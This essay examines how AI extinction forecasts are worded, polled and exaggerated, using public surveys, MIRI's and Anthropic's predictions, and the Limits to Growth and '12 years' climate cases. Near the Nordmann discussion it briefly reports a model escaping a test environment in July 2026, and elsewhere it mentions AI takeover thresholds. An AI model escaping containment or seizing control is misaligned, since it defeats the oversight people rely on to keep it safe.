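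The public's median estimate is about three times the 5% that AI researchers typically give, but the comparison is unreliable because the public's figures fall sharply when the question asks for odds instead of percentages.

Most polls don't ask for a number. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters and asked about likelihood instead. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI.

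These polls differ mainly in what they asked.

| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, US | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 18% very, 28% somewhat |
| April 2023 | YouGov, US | How likely is AI to end the human race? | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Summer 2024 | Rethink Priorities, Britain | Name the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
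| August 2025 | YouGov, US | Choose up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | 16% chose AI |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov, US | How concerned are you that "a technology" will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, US | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

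An article about public fear of AI could quote any figure from 9% to 73%.

### How the question changes the answer

When asked "How concerned are you?", people can say they are very concerned because they think extinction is likely or because it would be the worst thing that could ever happen. Quinnipiac's wording is also easier to agree with than YouGov's, since a person can worry that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival and still expect people to deal with the threat. The rise from 46% to 73% therefore doesn't measure how far opinion moved in three years.

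Mentioning a particular danger raises the figures too. Before bringing up any causes, YouGov's April 2023 poll asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. The general figure should be at least as high, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried about the end of humanity. AI researchers made the same kind of mistake when AI Impacts asked them about extinction caused by a loss of control.

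Poll results differ most when people have to choose among dangers. In the 2023 poll, 25% of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes, only 2% chose aliens. The public probably hadn't become that much less afraid of aliens in two years. People who rate one danger at a time can call each of them "somewhat likely" without much thought, but to choose from a list, they have to compare the dangers. The figure for AI fell from 44% to 16% between the same two polls, while 55% chose nuclear war in the second.

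Fewer still mention AI if nobody suggests it. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Climate change came first with 58%, then nuclear and similar weapons with 42%. Nine percent named AI, which came well behind asteroids and other dangers from space. In an earlier YouGov poll that listed AI as an option, about 17% chose it. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people don't think of AI until they see it listed, and that others think of it but are afraid of looking silly.

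Time limits matter as much for the public as they do for experts. About half of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% said so about the next ten years. Someone who calls extinction by AI "likely" without giving a deadline may be thinking of something centuries away.

Smaller changes to a poll can make very little difference. Before its 2023 poll of 1,000 people, YouGov had asked more than 20,000 people the same question about AI, straight after a question that quoted warnings of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics said that this order could have biased the answers. In the second poll, YouGov moved the question quoting the warnings to later and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share who were concerned was 46% both times.

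### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after the Anthropic researchers' posts. On 10 September, two days after the first post, YouGov asked people in Britain whether the possibility of AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who sees a 2% chance and someone who sees a 98% chance could both reasonably answer "realistic", so we can't tell from the answers how many people had become certain.

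News reports made Americans' answers sound stronger than they were. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was fairly careful, and the summary beneath it said that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' headline on the same day, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), used "fear" instead of "see risk". Two days later, Landymore (2026) wrote about a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. All three articles may well be about the same poll. If so, reports of the public's opinion went from seeing a risk to being terrified within two days, losing the qualifiers much as reports of an expert's opinion do.

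When Quinnipiac asked Americans what AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. People who were sure that AI would soon kill everyone would presumably want it stopped, so these answers don't suggest that most people expect such a catastrophe. Quinnipiac also asked which worried Americans more, and 52% chose people using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

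It is hard to tell how much the posts themselves changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026. Both groups had heard three more years of expert warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain why only one became more worried. Politics is probably part of the explanation. In late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

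In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share the pollsters describe as little changed since March. The warnings of early September may have made people more afraid of extinction without changing what they expected from the AI they use every day, which Hubinger had also called low-risk.

Experiments are better than polls at isolating the effect of a warning. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but they remained more concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The headlines seem to have worried people without convincing them that the end is near. But these were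 general warnings. To test the effect of a probability, an experimenter would have to show some people "AI could kill everyone" and others "one researcher sees a 10% chance", then ask both groups how likely they think it is.

### Certainty, worry and dismissal

An expert's estimate can leave a listener certain, vaguely worried, or dismissive. Listeners who are certain believe that AI will destroy humanity, perhaps by a particular date. Those who are vaguely worried think it could happen, or even that it probably will, but they have no settled idea of the odds and don't do much about it. Those who are dismissive treat the chance as zero or as too small to think about.

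In The Argument's June 2026 poll, about 27% of American voters called extinction likely. Anyone certain of extinction would presumably have called it likely, so 27% is a rough upper limit on the share who were certain. The real share was probably much smaller, because people use "likely" for anything from an even chance to near certainty. The September posts could have raised that share.

Only 6% of the voters in that poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, only about 2% thought it likely and did. The magazine's headline was that the first group "don't care", which is unfair to voters who rank AI third, or who think extinction is coming and no politician can prevent it. Still, if a quarter of the electorate were convinced that AI was about to kill them, it would be strange for nearly all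 of them to care more about other issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

Surveys can produce answers that sound much more certain. When Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for a 2021 study of climate anxiety, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Some may have meant it literally, while others may have chosen the strongest available way to say that they were frightened or angry. A pollster who offered the same statement about AI might well find many people who seemed certain, and it would be hard to know how many had been certain before they were asked.

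Many people dismiss the risk, but how many depends on what counts as dismissal. In 2023, 10% of Americans said it was impossible for AI to end humanity. In September 2026, 11% told Quinnipiac they were not concerned at all about AI's threat to human survival, and another 14% said they were not so concerned. The many people who answered about 1% when Rethink Priorities surveyed them are harder to classify. They may have meant "practically never", but a real 1% chance of extinction this century would be an enormous danger.

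Most people seem to be somewhere in between, and the evidence fits vague worry better than certainty. Their worry doesn't stop them from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of them still use it every week. In the 2023 American poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. Perhaps using AI makes its abilities harder to dismiss, though frequent users were also likely to be younger, and the young worried more.

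People's worry about AI may not stay vague. Jain compares it to opinion on abortion in the United States, where polls hadn't shown how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. On that view, voters who now rank AI below most other issues could change their minds very quickly after a serious accident.

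## Who gains when a forecast is told as a prophecy

Polls suggest that most people are worried about AI without being certain of disaster. Some of the people who warn them are certain or nearly certain, and a newspaper that presents them that way is reporting them correctly. In other cases the expert was unsure, and someone else, sometimes the expert's own organization, made the forecast sound certain. Journalists, campaigners, companies and sceptics can all gain from that change, whether or not they intend it.

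### When the certainty is the speaker's own

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The title is conditional and gives no date, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally and are very confident it is true. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, objects to "such a hyperbolic title". Readers who take the title as hyperbole, an exaggeration not meant literally, will think Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than they are.

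Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, distinguishes the title's claim from two others in the book: that humanity may well build superintelligence with methods like today's, and that the world should take drastic action to stop this until better methods exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the title's claim an easy prediction, but they do not think it is easy to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence soon.

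The title therefore doesn't imply any particular p(doom). Two people who believe it can give very different estimates of the overall risk if they disagree about whether governments will prevent superintelligence. Harms dislikes p(doom) partly because it hides this difference, and says that he and his colleagues predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

Harms was answering a review by a philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can overpower humanity. If superintelligence is built, his estimate of the risk is 2.9%, and this is the figure to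 compare with the title. He disputes the title's claim about what superintelligence would do, not whether it will exist, and headline writers did not create that disagreement.

Harms attributes the authors' certainty to many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and he doesn't want readers to copy it. He thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book has made a mistake. That standard is sensible, but most people who see the title will never read the book.

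MIRI has also dropped the condition itself. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In the next sentence they shorten this to say that laboratories are "currently building tech that is likely to cause human extinction". They may think the condition is close to being met, since the laboratories are trying to build superintelligence. But a reader who sees only the shorter version can't tell that better methods would change the outcome.

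### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic predicted AI's capabilities rather than a catastrophe, but its wording shows how a possibility can come to sound more certain before any journalist reports it. Its head, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) thought it could come as early as 2026. Anthropic (2025) sent policy recommendations to the White House in March 2025 and summarized them on its website. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

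| Date | Where | When powerful AI will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer |
| March 2025 | The submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | The submission's introduction | "will be built during this Administration", so by January 2029 |
| March 2025 | The web page | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
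| January 2026 | Amodei's second essay | perhaps in one to two years, perhaps considerably later |

The web page attributes "we expect" to Amodei's first essay, but he wrote only "could" there. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed this out in its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. As with the university press releases, the strongest version came from the organization's own summary, in this case Anthropic's.

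Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, which he still considered very concerning. Anthropic had given no probability for its prediction, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He also made the prediction checkable by specifying that powerful AI should be able to do practically all AI research without human help, as well as most scientific and office work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

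Even then, the failure would be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because someone who gives 50% expects to be wrong half the time. Suppose an observer starts out trusting both forecasts equally. Greenblatt's forecast gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving, and Anthropic's gave it 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the observer should favour Greenblatt by about 1.9 to 1 (94% to 50%). If it does, the observer should favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1 (50% to 6%). A missed date proves a prophecy wrong but only slightly reduces the credibility of a forecaster who gave even odds.

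The prediction also looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2025. Greenblatt calculated that, if Anthropic was right, AI should be making research engineers nearly three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. He expected about 1.75 times by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up from their internal models at about 12 times. That is far above what Greenblatt expected, although the figure seems to cover research in general, not just engineering, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

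METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on which the AI 2027 team based its November forecast, supports the same conclusion. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. Earlier in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had already raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

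Amodei's original sentence will still be true whatever happens by July 2027, because "could" allows for either outcome. Only the web page's prediction, which says "we expect", could turn out to be wrong.

### Godfathers and prophets

Journalists often call Geoffrey Hinton the "godfather of AI". They also use the title for Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, at least a thousand times LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%. Readers of a headline that attributes a warning to "the godfather of AI" learn that the speaker is eminent, but not why he believes the warning or whether his peers agree.

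Hinton is eminent for his work on neural networks, not for a record of good forecasts. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Critics have often retold this as a failed five-year prophecy and left out the second figure, although hospitals still needed radiologists after ten years too.

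Campaigners rely on Hinton's reputation too. Bensinger and colleagues introduce Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever as the three most cited living scientists in AI. They then quote Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50%. Hinton's citations are a good reason to listen to him about how AI works, but they don't help a reader choose between his two figures.

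The word "prophet" usually serves the opposite purpose. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, by the software engineer Duncan (2026), begins with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and moves to a history of the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, with headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan thinks this history matters because people from that community now want the public to trust them about AI. Cal Newport likewise drew attention to the conduct of Anthropic's researchers when he accused them of having threatened to kill billions.

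A forecaster's character is sometimes relevant. If a probability rests only on the forecaster's judgement, a listener can reasonably ask whether that person has been sensible about other things. But Yudkowsky and Soares also give arguments about how developers train AI, and those arguments would be equally good or bad if a stranger had made them.

### Reading AI forecasts as religion

Scholars of religion were comparing AI forecasts with apocalyptic beliefs long before the public worried about p(doom). In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci examined popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass humans and people to live on as software. Geraci found that these books shared a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the present world is badly flawed, a new one will soon replace it, and people will enter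 it in perfected bodies. He also argued that such promises helped robotics and AI researchers win prestige and money.

Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect destruction with no new world afterwards. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both outlooks in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), drawing on fieldwork with people who want to use technology to transcend human limits and with groups preoccupied with superintelligence. In her account, some people hope for the same future that others dread. Most listeners already know stories about judgement and the end of the world, which may help to explain why the public so easily hears AI predictions as prophecy.

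Amodei has made a similar criticism from inside the industry. In 2024 he complained that some AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In 2026 he objected to thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, and wrote that nothing in his essay was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". The contrast benefits him by making Anthropic look like the sober alternative to both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers, though he may also be right about them.

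Calling a claim religious doesn't refute it. People spoke of nuclear weapons in apocalyptic terms throughout the Cold War, and the missiles were real. But if stories about the end of the world attract believers whether or not they are true, the number of people who believe one is a poor guide to its truth. A critic still has to answer the arguments and measurements behind the claim.

A review in the online magazine Inference reads *AI 2027* partly as fiction meant to win readers over to "millenarian thought", the belief that a total transformation of the world is near. The reviewer also objects that researchers are short of computing power for experiments, not of programmers. He therefore expected AI that surpasses the best human programmers to make research between 20% and three times faster, while the scenario has it five times faster. Later evidence can test that estimate, but not whether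 "millenarian" is too strong a word. By November 2026 the *AI 2027* team calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, before such a programmer existed, so the reviewer's range may turn out too low.

### Predictions as a way to win support

Sociologists of technology study what people achieve by making a prediction, whether or not it comes true. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described how engineers and companies use expectations to attract money and allies. Once enough people accept a promise, it becomes an obligation, because sponsors expect results and rivals feel they must keep up. The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and chip makers later planned around a slower version of the trend, which helped keep it going.

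Anthropic's submission to the White House fits this account well. Anthropic told officials that powerful AI would arrive while they were still in office, then asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and tighter controls on exports of AI chips. It also asked the government to find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work, which would make the government an enormous customer for companies like Anthropic. These requests are more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. But Anthropic also asked the government to develop the ability to test AI models, including Anthropic's own, for dangers, which would bring the company more scrutiny.

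A warning, like a promise, can win support. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen argued that sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are AI companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors. He invests in AI companies and would gain from less regulation, so the same suspicion applies to him.

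Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is hard to explain with either theory alone. Four days after Coxon's resignation, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported Amodei's belief that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. He has also called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Perhaps Anthropic gives up little by issuing the warnings, and gets credit for caution while staying ahead. Or perhaps Amodei means them and thinks a company that slowed down alone would only lose its influence. An outsider would see much the same behaviour either way.

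Cotra mentions Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview. It isn't conclusive, because lawyers like to list every possible risk.

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized a way that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology exaggerated possibilities without lying. They began with "if" and a remote possibility, then treated its consequences as a problem that needed attention now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply his phrase for this, the "radical foreshortening of the conditional", to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. In their view, dramatic AI futures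 attract attention as hype does, and take it away from harms that are already happening.

The two sentences by Bensinger and colleagues clearly show what Nordmann meant. But shortening the conditional is a smaller mistake when the world's richest companies are working to make the condition true. Bareis and colleagues, who searched for their papers in September 2024, argue that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved. Since then, parts of these futures have become measurable, including how much AI speeds up AI research, and in July 2026 a model escaped from a test environment.

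### What newspapers, campaigners and sceptics gain

Newspapers gain readers, though the best evidence suggests that each alarming word adds only a few. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed thousands of experiments in which Upworthy had shown different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%, so a headline that would have got 1,000 clicks got about 1,023. Words associated with fear slightly lowered the click rate. An editor who makes a forecast sound more frightening may therefore gain less than critics of the press assume. A predicted date also gives newspapers a second story when the expert changes it, as happened with AI 2027 in January 2026.

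Campaigners gain urgency, and a short, absolute title is easier to publicize than a probability distribution. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares gives no date for the end of humanity, but on its first anniversary they and Duncan Sabien published a review of the year titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). The review mentions praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and says that a congressman held up the book in Congress.

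The same certainty can defeat a campaigner's purpose, because people have little reason to work for a treaty if disaster will happen with or without one. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A campaigner needs people to believe that disaster is likely if they do nothing and much less likely if they act, so leaving out that condition harms the campaign more than leaving out the probability.

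In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in 40 days, and mentions no conditions. They repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. His prediction was false, but it worked as a warning. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people make prophecies of doom to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things didn't turn out so badly. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster, so a campaigner who uses this argument ought to be able to point to what people did differently.

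Sceptics gain a claim that is easier to defeat. Arguing that a 10% risk is really 0.1% takes a lot of work, but a prediction that the world will end in 2027 fails if the world is still here in 2028. Judging forecasters this way can be unfair to those who never made such a prediction. It is fairer to those who make confident, dated predictions, and Greenblatt asked only that people who believed Anthropic's prediction admit it if it fails. Sceptics also have good reason to be dissatisfied with forecasters who say only that catastrophe "could" happen, because that claim can never be wrong.

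Critics can be too quick to dismiss forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly underestimated it. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

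Todd also notes that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. By the autumn, a sceptic who had declared the scenario a failure in January would have had to ignore a good deal of evidence or take back much of that verdict.

### The Limits to Growth

Environmental forecasts went through the same process decades earlier. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model to simulate population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources to 2100. In its "standard run", which assumed no major changes in human behavior, the world economy and population grew too large and then collapsed during the 21st century. In other runs, which assumed early limits on growth, they stabilized.

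*The Limits to Growth* said that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year. It left the numbers off the vertical axes and kept the dates vague to draw attention to the shape of the curves. *Time* magazine nevertheless opened its article about the study with an imagined future in which Pittsburgh's furnaces were cold and survivors of a plague grew food along the freeways of Los Angeles.

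The best-known complaint against the book is that it predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Ronald Bailey made it in *Forbes* in 1989, and others repeated it for years. The dates come from a table of how long known reserves would last under different assumptions. If reserves would last s years at present use, and use grows at a rate r each year, they will last

years = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

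Oil reserves in 1972 would have lasted 31 years at constant use. With use growing by 3.9% a year, they would have lasted about 20 years (ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) ÷ 0.039).

| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left if use grows | The same with five times the reserves | Date that critics quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 |

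Bailey took the column with the earliest dates and added the years to 1972, without mentioning that the column assumed nobody would find any more of the resources. The column next to it allowed for the new discoveries that the table's compilers expected. Its dates for all three resources have also passed, and the world hasn't run out of any of them. Companies look for more of a resource when its price rises, so reserves grow. The table was therefore a poor guide to what would happen, though not in the way the critics claimed.

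*The Limits to Growth* (1972) also predicted that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and that the most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline". Graham Turner's *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008) found that the data up to 2000 matched the standard run fairly well. This doesn't confirm the collapse, because several runs showed growth in those decades, including some that ended well.

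Some critics did address the model. In 1972 three reviewers in *The New York Times* dismissed it as "garbage in, garbage out" because its results depended on doubtful assumptions about technology and prices. This criticism was better than the one about gold, but much harder to repeat in a sentence.

### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published a report on what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C. In scenarios that met this limit with little or no temporary overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. *The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", with the 12 years counted from 2018 to 2030. Campaigners and politicians soon shortened this to 12 years to save the planet.

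Each shorter version changed what would happen at the deadline. The slogan turned 2030 from the report's milestone towards a target governments had chosen into the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She kept the condition, but her opponents treated the remark as a prophecy. She later said it had been dry humour and that nobody should have taken it literally.

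Several scientists objected, including some who had worked on the report. Jim Skea, who co-chaired one of the panel's working groups, told the Associated Press that things get worse as the world gets hotter but that there is "no cliff edge". Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, wrote in *Why protesters should be wary of "12 years to climate breakdown" rhetoric* (2019) that people should stop saying something globally bad would happen in 2030. He said that bad things were already happening and that every half a degree mattered. He worried about what a generation of protesters would think when 2030 came and the world was still there.

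In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned that a fixed deadline could push governments into rash emergency measures, or make people give up once it had passed. They held the IPCC partly responsible and wanted it to challenge the deadline openly. The slogan probably helped campaigners in 2019, when huge numbers of people joined climate protests, though nobody can say how many would have come without it.

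A deadline makes more sense for AI than for climate change in one respect. Allen could say that nothing special happens at 1.5°C, but people who fear an AI takeover think there is a critical threshold. Mowshowitz distinguishes a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the possibly later times when AI is visibly in charge or everyone is dead. If such a point exists, campaigners are right that time could run out, but nobody knows when.

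Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically pass that point in 2027 but probably won't. He worries that since the METR report, some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome rather than a possibility. He thinks a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

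## Ways to state AI risk so that the conditions survive

Experts can choose how to state a forecast, though they can't stop newspapers or campaigners from shortening it. Some critics would keep extinction probabilities out of government decisions. Others would keep the numbers but present them differently, and psychologists have tested several of the alternatives.

### Whether to give a number at all

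In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the premise that a government must justify a probability it uses to restrict people's freedom, whereas someone giving odds on a horse race needn't explain them. The government owes that justification to those who lose by the decision, such as companies that can no longer release their AI models openly.

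Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar events, as car insurers do, or reason from a reliable model of the situation. In one story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and from this puts the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. Without either, a forecaster can point to a good record of past predictions. In their view none of these works for extinction by AI, because it has no precedents and no reliable theory, and success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

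They also show that a forecaster's record reveals little about very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would give a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance, ten thousand times too high. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point each time. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So if people who give AI extinction a 1% chance are too high, their records couldn't reveal it, though none of this shows that they are.

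Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that lets companies develop AI as fast as they like is betting that the benefits outweigh the danger, even if nobody states the odds. Grace would rather hear the stated guesses of many well-informed people than rely on the unstated guess of whoever has to decide.

Investors routinely estimate the chances of one-off events. Nobody can calculate how often a particular company goes bankrupt, but its share price reflects what investors think of the chance, and other people act on that price. Markets show that institutions can work with subjective probabilities. That doesn't make a p(doom) as trustworthy as a share price, because investors lose money when they are wrong, while nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

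The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor are fine with forecasters publishing as long as every forecast comes with an explanation of its method and evidence, but they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only combine researchers' guesses. Grace disagrees about the surveys, but she too calls the figures rough, and thinks they are usually a better reason for urgent further study than for acting on the exact numbers.

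Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that these claims are forecasts too, and asks how much more likely restrictions would make extinction. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a stake in the answer.

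One of Hickman's own examples shows that numbers let readers check whether estimates are consistent. Someone puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times the original estimate. Hickman describes the change as a tenfold increase, which would be consistent, so the "one in a thousand" is probably a slip. Readers couldn't have found the inconsistency if she had written only that a negligible risk would become a small one.

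### Words or numbers

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, assigns fixed probabilities to everyday words. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave eight sentences from its reports to more than 11,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability the IPCC had in mind. One sentence said it was very likely that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took this to mean around 70%.

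People generally read the climate panel's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% interpreted the terms correctly. Even when people saw numbers too, only 40% did. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct answers.

Verbal scales work especially badly for AI risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Unless he meant more than 33%, the climate panel's scale would call that "unlikely", a term that also covers a chance of one in a billion. The headline "AI unlikely to kill everyone, says Anthropic researcher" would be accurate on this scale but would reverse the point of his warning.

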